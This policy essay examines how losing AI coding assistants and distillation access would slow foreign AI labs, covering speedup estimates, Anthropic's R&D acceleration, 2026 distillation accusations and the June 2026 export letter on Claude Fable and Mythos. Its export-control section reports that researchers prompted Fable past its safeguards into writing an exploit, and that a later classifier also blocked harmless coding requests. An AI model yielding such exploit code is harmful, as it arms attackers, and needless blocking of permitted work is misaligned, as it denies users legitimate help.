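By Amdahl's law, the speedup of a whole project depends on how much of its time goes to the part that gets faster. A lab that is short of chips therefore gets less out of the same coding assistant. If it spends 15% of its time on coding, 70% waiting and 15% on judgement, tripling its coding speed makes the whole project only 1.11 times as fast.

| | Better-supplied lab (30% coding) | Lab short of chips (15% coding) |
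|---|---|---|
| Speed-up if coding is twice as fast | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| Speed-up if coding is three times as fast | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Speed-up if coding takes no time at all | 1.43 | 1.18 |
| Extra project time if coding drops from three times as fast to twice | 6% | 3% |
| Extra project time if the lab loses every assistant | 25% | 11% |

The lower rows show how much longer a project takes if a lab loses access. If the better-supplied lab loses its assistant and the substitute makes coding only twice as fast, the project takes 85% of the original time instead of 80%, which is about 6% longer. A project that would have taken 40 weeks takes 42.5. Switching tools can add nearly as much delay again. If testing the new tool and rewriting scripts holds up the whole project for two weeks, the project takes 44.5 weeks.

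The loss is small partly because coding takes up so little of the project once an assistant has sped it up. If the better-supplied lab had to switch from an assistant that made coding ten times faster to one that made it five times faster, coding would take twice as long, but the whole project would take only 4% longer.

Real projects don't fit this formula exactly. An engineer can write code while a test run is going, and if the run will last until Friday, finishing the code on Tuesday saves no time. At other times the chips stand idle because the code isn't ready, and then faster coding saves more time than the formula predicts. An assistant may also help with research judgement. If the better-supplied lab's assistant also made judgement 1.5 times faster and the substitute didn't, the project would take 16% longer with the substitute, instead of 6%. Epoch's results suggest that models are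 still weak at research judgement, so this may not be a large part of the loss yet.

### Kernels and the wait for compute

Assistants can also shorten the wait for compute by writing faster kernels. If better kernels cut waiting time by a tenth, on top of coding that is three times faster, the better-supplied lab's speed-up would rise from 1.25 to 1.33, and that of the lab short of chips from 1.11 to 1.20. For the lab short of chips, a few good kernels could therefore save 7% of the original project time, compared with 10% from making all its coding three times faster.

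It is less clear whether the lab needs a foreign assistant to get those kernels. The Claude models that wrote two advanced kernels in *Ask, Don't Equip* received a lot of human guidance. ByteDance has built its own specialist model, which Clark (2026) covered in *Import AI 448* in March. According to daily.dev's summary, ByteDance fine-tuned its Seed1.6 model into an agent for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and the agent achieved the best results to date on KernelBench, a kernel-writing benchmark. The best substitute for Claude on this job could therefore be a narrow domestic model rather than a general assistant. However, the KernelBench results don't show that ByteDance's own training runs got faster.

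Chinese labs that want to use Huawei's chips also have to adapt code written for Nvidia's. Engineers rewrite the kernels for a different chip and different programming tools, then check that the results still match. An assistant ought to be useful here, because the old kernel provides an exact standard for testing the new one. But models have had much less public Huawei code to learn from than Nvidia code. The kernels in *Ask, Don't Equip* and ByteDance's record are both for Nvidia chips, so they give little evidence of how well assistants adapt code for Huawei's.

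### How fast one leading lab improves its models

The most direct evidence on model improvement comes from Anthropic, whose statements changed during 2026. In April it said AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling, although its staff had reported a median fourfold gain in output in a survey the month before. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research questioned that survey, asking what the question had been and how long people had spent on it. METR (2026) had already criticized the use of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report, partly because of its small sample.

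By August, Anthropic's public estimate of the speedup had moved to "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, with the true figure possibly higher. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early November the company told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be the plausible cause.

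Anthropic also announced that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree, tried to work out what that means for research. If code output grows by a factor *M*, and researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on code, then a standard economic model (Cobb–Douglas) puts their total output at

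$$U = M^{\beta}$$

times the old level, assuming that AI helps with nothing except code. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is 2.83. Kwa found that the answer hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other research work.

The answer is more sensitive to how useful each line of code is. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial wrote more lines per task when they had AI, perhaps 1.83 times as many, though Kwa calls that figure sketchy. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code grew by a factor of only 4.4, and researchers' output roughly doubled. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5. Demirer and colleagues' results are a reason to go lower, because lines of code rose far more in their data than anything else they counted.

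METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate since October 2025, measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

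A lab can speed up for reasons other than coding assistants. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thought that other causes had probably mattered at Anthropic too in late 2025, but guessed that AI's help now accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate.

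Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that, because of AI, progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The figure surprised them. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was below 4%. Their estimate is only as reliable as METR's figures, and it may not apply to Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's staff can use unreleased models, so a foreign lab that pays for Claude Code would probably gain less, even with the same number of chips.

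### Compute or ideas

If compute is a large part of what limits progress, then for the pace of progress to rise 1.7 times, researchers must have sped up by much more than 1.7 times. Two ways of estimating their speedup give quite different answers.

Kwa used a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is

$$R = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where *L* is how much faster researchers work and *C* is how much more compute they have. With the same compute, researchers who are 2.83 times as fast speed up research 1.77 times, and doubling the pace takes researchers who are about 3.5 times as fast.

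Cotra, who also works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, thinks researchers would have to speed up much more to double overall progress. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Those improvements come from researchers' work and the compute they use for experiments. If the two matter equally, the required speedup in researchers' work is the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses they would need to work about ten times as fast. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside.

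Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain from coding assistants at about twelve times, which fits Cotra's estimate. But that figure is self-reported, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI tools had sped them up when the tools had actually slowed them down.

If capability depends on methods as well as on training compute, as in Cotra's account, better methods can improve a model without a bigger training run. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take chips. A lab with a good assistant and few chips could therefore have enough compute for the final training run but not for the experiments needed to find better methods.

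For a lab that is about to lose an assistant, Kwa's kind of formula gives about twice the estimated delay that the time-share formula does. The time-share formula treats a project as a fixed list of steps, so faster coding can only shorten the coding steps. Kwa's kind of formula allows for the lab rearranging its work, for example by writing more analysis code to learn more from each experiment. With the same 30% share for coding, making coding three times faster gives a speed-up of 3<sup>0.3</sup> = 1.39 instead of 1.25. If the lab has to switch to a substitute that makes coding only twice as fast, the same progress takes 13% longer instead of 6%. For the lab short of chips, it takes 6% longer instead of 3%.

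Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 is closer to zero, the value for the fixed list, than to one, the value for Kwa's main formula. Kwa doubts that AI research is that rigid and thinks the elasticity is at least 0.5. At 0.3, coding at Anthropic would have to be about 114 times faster to account for the eightfold rise in code, and researchers would be spending just 3.5% of their time coding. His argument is weaker if much of the new code is padding. On these assumptions, the two imaginary labs would take between 3% and 13% longer to make the same progress if the substitute is two thirds as fast at coding and no worse at judgement.

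## The difference between using an assistant and training on its outputs

The delays estimated so far come from losing an assistant's help with writing code and fixing bugs. A lab can also distill a foreign model, which means using its outputs as training data. A lab can do either without the other. An engineer can have Claude write a kernel without training a model on the code, and a researcher can write a script by hand to collect a million of Claude's answers for training.

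A lab that loses access to an assistant can no longer get its help with new work, but it keeps the answers it saved and can still train on them. Those answers lose value only gradually, as better models come out that the lab cannot query.

### How distillation works

The lab first collects prompts, such as physics problems or programming requests. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. Software then removes the wrong or badly formatted ones. Finally, the lab fine-tunes its own model, the student, to predict each remaining answer one token at a time. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says such a dataset usually has around a million prompts and thinks that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. Lambert also thinks the answers would be very hard to train on without the teacher's written reasoning, which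 suppliers of hosted models generally hide.

Distillation used to mean something more exact. In the version that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid y_{<t})\,\log p_S(v \mid y_{<t})$$

where *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>S</sub> are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *v* after the text so far, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>. A lab that sees only the teacher's finished text has to minimize

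$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t}\log p_S(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where *y*<sub>t</sub> is the one token that the teacher picked. Suppose the teacher gives "for" a 60% chance of being the next word in a program and "while" a 35% chance. With the first formula, the student learns both numbers from one example. With the second, it sees only "for", and needs many similar examples to learn that "while" was a reasonable choice. Hosted models don't reveal enough for the first method, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, so what people now call distillation is closer to ordinary training on synthetic data.

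### What the student learns

Distillation helps most when a lab moves into a field where its model can solve almost no problems. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which the American labs are far ahead. Reinforcement learning does little for a model that never solves a problem, because every attempt gets the same score. Training on a stronger model's worked answers teaches the model to solve some problems, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further. The model also picks up the stronger model's superficial habits, which is why some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude.

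A student model gets much less of what its teacher gained from reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that this stage produces the real jumps in ability and requires a model to learn from its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor replacement because they contain steps that the student would not have taken. The lab must therefore generate the attempts on its own chips, which according to Interconnects takes most of the computing used in reinforcement learning. Distillation saves the lab chip time earlier in training, because the supplier's chips produce the answers. But reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to, so Lambert expects distillation to matter less and less.

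A smaller, unexpected model is often a better teacher than the strongest one, according to Lambert, and the builders of the leading open datasets for reasoning have had a very hard time switching to the strongest models as teachers. Some teachers even make the student worse. A lab that loses Claude as a teacher may therefore find a good substitute among open-weight models, which also give it the full probabilities. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Dependence on American models could thus be lower for training material than for labor.

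### A shortcut past the data industry

American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to find experts in mathematics, medicine or finance, who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren describes this as distilling from people. Chinese labs distill from the American models instead, which is far cheaper and easier for much the same quality. Beren has a stake in the argument because his company, Zyphra, also prefers to get data from models rather than people.

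A lab that relies on distillation doesn't learn to get training data any other way. Buying data from people means recruiting them, writing instructions, checking their work and finding out which kinds of data improve a model. A lab that has always distilled has little of this in place when it loses access to the model it learns from. It also has to keep collecting new outputs as better models are released. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), when Anthropic released a new model during an alleged distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

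Beren thinks China has plenty of experts and could build a data industry quickly. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent labs more than large companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have valuable data of their own. Neither estimates how many months recovery would take.

In the meantime, a lab can have its own model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the correct answers, and repeat. DeepSeek's work on R1 showed that reinforcement learning can teach a pretrained model to reason without worked examples, though this was less efficient and the resulting model was slightly odd. Both methods use more compute, so they are least suitable for a lab that is short of chips. If the lab also loses its coding assistant that day, it has to use a weaker one to write all the new data software.

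### What the suppliers' terms forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict the use of their models to build competing ones, including by customers in allied countries. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain sign with Anthropic's Irish company, under Irish law, but accept the same clause. According to Anthropic's legal pages, separate consumer terms cover individual plans, including the use of Claude Code through them. Those terms also bar developing competing products, so paying for Claude Code through engineers' personal subscriptions, as ByteDance did, would not avoid the restriction.

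The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers to use outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". It makes an exception for models that mainly sort or classify data, provided the customer doesn't distribute them. Google's terms for Gemini also cover competing models, while Anthropic's cover competing products of any kind.

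Anthropic and OpenAI both give customers ownership of their models' outputs. A lab can therefore own code that an assistant wrote and still break its contract by using that code to build a rival model.

Anthropic allows customers to train tools such as sentiment analyzers and content classifiers on Claude's outputs, according to its help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* It prohibits training general-purpose chatbots and "using Outputs as training targets for models". Taken alone, the second prohibition would also rule out the permitted classifiers, because a classifier trained on Claude's labels uses them as targets, so Anthropic presumably means targets for competing models. A sovereign model that a government offers to the public as a chatbot would almost certainly count as competing, but an unreleased research model might not.

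None of these clauses distinguishes using an assistant for work from training on its outputs. Read literally, they apply equally to an engineer who has Claude Code debug a rival model's training program and to one who trains a rival model on Claude's answers.

### Five cases

Suppose an assistant writes a program that deletes bad web pages from a training collection. The lab doesn't train the new model on any of the assistant's text, so it has received only labor. If the assistant instead labels thousands of pages as good or bad, and the lab trains a classifier on those labels to filter the collection, the assistant's judgement shapes the new model's training data. Both uses appear to break Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms if the final model competes with theirs. Anthropic's clause applies because the lab is using the service to build a competing model, and OpenAI's applies because both the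 code and the labels are outputs. OpenAI's exception would allow the lab to train the classifier, but probably not to use it to prepare data for a competing chatbot.

An assistant contributes more directly to training when it writes practice tasks and their tests. The student model attempts the tasks, and the tests determine which attempts the training program reinforces. The student still learns from its own attempts rather than by imitating the assistant's solutions. The terms appear to cover this use as well. Anthropic lists the bulk generation of tasks for reinforcement learning as one of the two aims of the campaigns it alleges, so it evidently considers this a form of distillation.

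When an assistant grades a new model's answers, each grade may be a single number, but over many attempts the grades train the new model to give the kind of answers the assistant rates highly. Both companies' terms also seem to forbid this for a competing model. Grading is expensive at scale, too. Beam's reinforcement learning took over 100 million attempts, and Lambert argues that labs cannot afford to use a model like Claude Fable as a grader.

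Working transcripts are the clearest case of distillation. They contain an engineer's request, the assistant's actions and the test results, and a model trained on them learns to work as the assistant does. Both companies' terms plainly bar using them to train a competing model. But the transcripts are a by-product of ordinary work, and the lab would train on them later, on its own machines, where the supplier couldn't see it. If 200 engineers each made 20 requests a day for 250 working days, the lab would have a million transcripts after a year, about as many as there are prompts in a typical fine-tuning dataset. Many would be near-duplicates or failures, but the test results would help the lab sort them.

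A lab can also train on an assistant's output without using the assistant, by collecting code that it wrote for other people and that they then published. The terms of service don't appear to cover this. They bind customers, and OpenAI's agreement counts as a customer's output only what the model produced from that customer's input. Anthropic also bars customers from helping someone else build a rival model, but publishing an ordinary program hardly amounts to that. Restricting access to the assistant cannot prevent this collection either. Assistants now write so much public code that every lab training on recent code is probably learning a little from Claude and Codex.

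Builders in allied countries face more legal uncertainty than demonstrated risk. Anthropic can suspend any customer it reasonably believes is breaking its clause on competing models. But according to Interconnects, American academics and open-model builders worried about similar terms in 2022 and 2023, and nobody took action against the smaller ones.

### The accusations of 2026

American companies and officials had accused Chinese labs of distillation before, most prominently after DeepSeek released R1 in 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told members of the House China Select Committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", Defense One (2026) reports. The same month, Anthropic gave numbers. It accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

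| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks the lab was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, harmless answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Anthropic attributed each campaign with "high confidence" and described the kinds of evidence it had, such as account records that matched senior Moonshot staff, but did not publish the records. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with all three labs, and in the same post it used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

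Lambert pointed out that Anthropic also did not reveal whether the exchanges came through Claude Code, its chat app or its programming interface. The 16 million figure therefore does not measure how much Chinese engineers rely on Claude to write code. Anthropic maintains that the volume and repetitiveness of the prompts set them apart from normal use, but this distinction may be harder to establish in general. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared finding unauthorized distillation among legitimate requests to looking for needles in a haystack.

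Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, took up the charge in a White House memo on 23 April. He accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation but named no companies. The memo committed the administration to sharing information with American labs and coordinating their defenses, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Kratsios conceded that distillation does not reproduce the full abilities of American models, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports. He claimed only that the resulting models could score comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations groundless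 and a smear on the country's AI industry.

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of using distillation to develop Kimi K3. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", he wrote in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. In another post, covered in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and condemned only the large-scale, covert kind.

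A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the accusation reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. China's Ministry of Commerce repeated the argument about timing in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry added that the charge had no evidence or legal basis and was a double standard, because many American companies distill Chinese models.

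If Xian's dates are right, Fable can't have contributed much to K3. Lambert reached the same conclusion, reasoning that fine-tuning on another model's answers is only the start of a long post-training process. Moonshot could still have used older Claude models, which Anthropic had accused it of distilling months earlier. The ministry is right that American companies learn from Chinese models, as Thinking Machines did. But Moonshot publishes its weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid the distillation it alleges.

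### How much distillation helped

Lambert used the February numbers to estimate how much the data could have helped train a model. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, used a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens, and he considers ten times that amount reasonable. He thought the data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At the same rate, DeepSeek's exchanges come to at most 4 billion tokens. Lambert called their likely effect negligible and guessed that a small team had been experimenting without most of the company knowing.

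Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, so the labs may have collected much more, from Claude or from other American models. But volume is a crude measure of benefit, because working out how to use another model's answers in training is a research problem. Lambert judged in Interconnects that distillation improves some skills a lot and others little, and that it is not a crucial factor in how well the Chinese labs post-train their models. Like Beren, he builds models with synthetic data from other people's models, so neither is a neutral observer.

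Anthropic claims a larger effect, writing that the labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". An article in Just Security draws on the same accusations to argue that engineering alone does not explain China's apparent gains in efficiency. Lambert could accept this weaker claim. A direct test would be to post-train the same model with and without the American answers and compare the results. Only the labs could run that test, and they have little reason to publish the results.

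## Who can cut off access, and by what means

The contract terms against building rival models apply to existing customers. The companies' own sales policies and American export law determine who can become a customer and stay one.

### What a rule can restrict

A company or government that wants to hold back a foreign model-builder can restrict its access to chips, rented computing, model weights or a running model. Each restriction deprives the lab of something different and falls under different rules, though people often call all four "AI export controls".

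| Object of control | What a foreign lab wants from it | Who could restrict it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for its own data center | The US Commerce Department, through export licenses |
| Rented computing | Time on processors in someone else's data center | The cloud company, through its contract, and the Commerce Department, through a rule of November 2026 |
| Model weights | A copy of a model to run or modify | The developer, by keeping the weights private; no specific export control applied |
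| Use of a running model | Answers over the internet | The supplier, through its terms, and the Commerce Department, through a letter to the supplier |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system for chips. Its rules also apply outside the United States, so the seller of an advanced chip made in Taiwan with American technology or equipment may need an American license to ship it. Companies that can't buy chips because a license is missing usually rent access to them instead. A Chinese company can train a model on rented servers in Malaysia and download it without any chip entering China.

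A lab that uses Claude Code receives only the model's answers, not chips or weights. A lab that cannot buy Nvidia chips can therefore still use Claude from a laptop, provided that Anthropic will serve it and the government allows it.

### Company sales rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of places where customers may use their models, and none includes mainland China. In July 2024 OpenAI also began blocking traffic to its programming interface from places not on its list. A supplier can easily apply a location rule because it can tell roughly where an internet connection comes from, but users can evade the rule as easily with a VPN, which routes the connection through another country. The rule also doesn't block a Chinese company's office in Singapore, because Singapore is a permitted place.

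In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if their controlling owners are in places it does not serve, wherever the companies themselves operate. The ban includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary therefore cannot use Claude even if all its engineers are Singaporean, but a Singaporean start-up with a 30% Chinese investor probably can. Neither OpenAI nor Google had announced a similar ownership test at the time.

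An ownership test is harder to enforce because the supplier has to know who the customer is. In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Ant and ByteDance were getting Claude through cloud services, Singapore subsidiaries and VPNs, and that Anthropic was trying to stop them, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. A VPN hides the user's location, a subsidiary can hide the parent company, and Anthropic may not deal directly with a customer who uses a cloud service. Personal subscriptions are probably even harder to catch, because an engineer's name and payment card reveal little about their employer.

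The hidden markers in Claude Code were part of this enforcement, and Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said that stronger safeguards had since replaced them. But nearly eight months after the ownership rule took effect, the Chinese labs that foreigners toured were still using Claude.

### The withdrawn control on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) created category 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Open-weight models were exempt.

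The control also applied to weights that foreign companies produced by training covered models in foreign data centers on chips subject to American rules. Fine-tuned or compressed versions of those weights needed a license too. Companies from a short list of favored countries could receive American weights without a license if they stored them in a sufficiently secure facility. A cloud provider that helped a customer from outside those countries train a covered model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it, and to apply for a license if so.

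The Trump administration never enforced the rule. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The rule was not formally removed until November 2026.

Enforcing the weights control would have made little difference to users of coding assistants, because using a hosted model does not transfer its weights to the user. The rule could have mattered more to a government that wanted to run an American model on its own machines, or to a model developer outside the favored countries that rented American servers for a very large training run.

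### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use, including in Claude Code. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to find and fix security flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

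Accounts of the next few days differ. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that exposed minor flaws. It later tested other models on the same software. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit. If those results are right, foreigners who were denied Fable could have used a Chinese model for this task. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result.

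At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a license to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Permanent residents of the United States did not count as foreign nationals. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to the Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) carried.

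Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It also objected that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt new releases.

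All other Anthropic models stayed available, so Claude Code kept working, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the best model, and a foreign lab lost only Fable's advantage over Opus. If a well-supplied lab's coding had fallen from three times as fast to twice as fast for the 19 days until Fable came back, it would have lost about one day of progress, by the earlier calculation. That may be an overestimate, since Fable had been out for only three days and few engineers could have reorganized their work around it. An order covering every Claude model would have disrupted users' work far more.

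Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, from the license requirement for Mythos. The listed organizations were American and operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect each service. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos, including for foreign partners.

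Fable came back with a new classifier, a small model that Anthropic had trained to check requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stopped harmless coding and debugging requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. The settlement made Fable slightly worse as a coding assistant for everyone. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and a share of its computing power for joint research.

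OpenAI limited access to a model without receiving a letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, at the government's request. OpenAI had shared the partners' names with the government and described the arrangement as short-term. The legal framework was voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

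Companies take a voluntary request more seriously once they have seen what the government can do if they refuse. In July, a member of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, how the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

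Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter. Under American export rules, BIS can write privately to one company and tell it that a transaction now requires a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comments that usually precede a regulation. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a wider rule. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

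The June letter was unusual because it applied to every foreign person in the world and to the use of a model rather than the shipment of a product. Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. It is hard to see how that regulation justifies cutting off a programmer in Canada. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown acknowledged that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using those grounds against every foreigner regardless of country.

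Lawyers also doubted that the government could call remote use an export. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer in California, the regulations treat that as an export to China. But this applies only if the company "releases" the technology, meaning that the engineer actually learns something about it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user of Fable does not, since they never see its weights, architecture or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies still rely on, it also said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

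Commerce could reply that a model differs from other cloud software because a rival can distill it. If enough answers let a Chinese lab reproduce the model, selling answers amounts to releasing the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to source code. The distillation argument is also factually weak, since even Kratsios conceded that distillation does not reproduce a model's full abilities.

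Rozenshtein suggested a way around the problem of release. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A model's answer might meet that definition if it explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, and the company plainly releases its answers to the user. This theory fits the government's worry about cyberattacks better than it fits model-building. A program that filters web pages or schedules a training run is probably not necessary for any controlled item, so most of what a coding assistant writes for an AI lab would fall outside the definition. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answers.

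Despite these doubts, the order is not plainly illegal. Rozenshtein saw "at least a facially plausible legal framework", and no court had considered whether these old opinions on cloud software should apply to a frontier model. Other statutes wouldn't have served Commerce much better. The sanctions law that the Treasury uses against Russia already covers some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. It also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

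Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, and signaled that it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute. *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (MLex, 2026) reports that the company also claimed a contractual right to use Fable, which it called integral to its platform.

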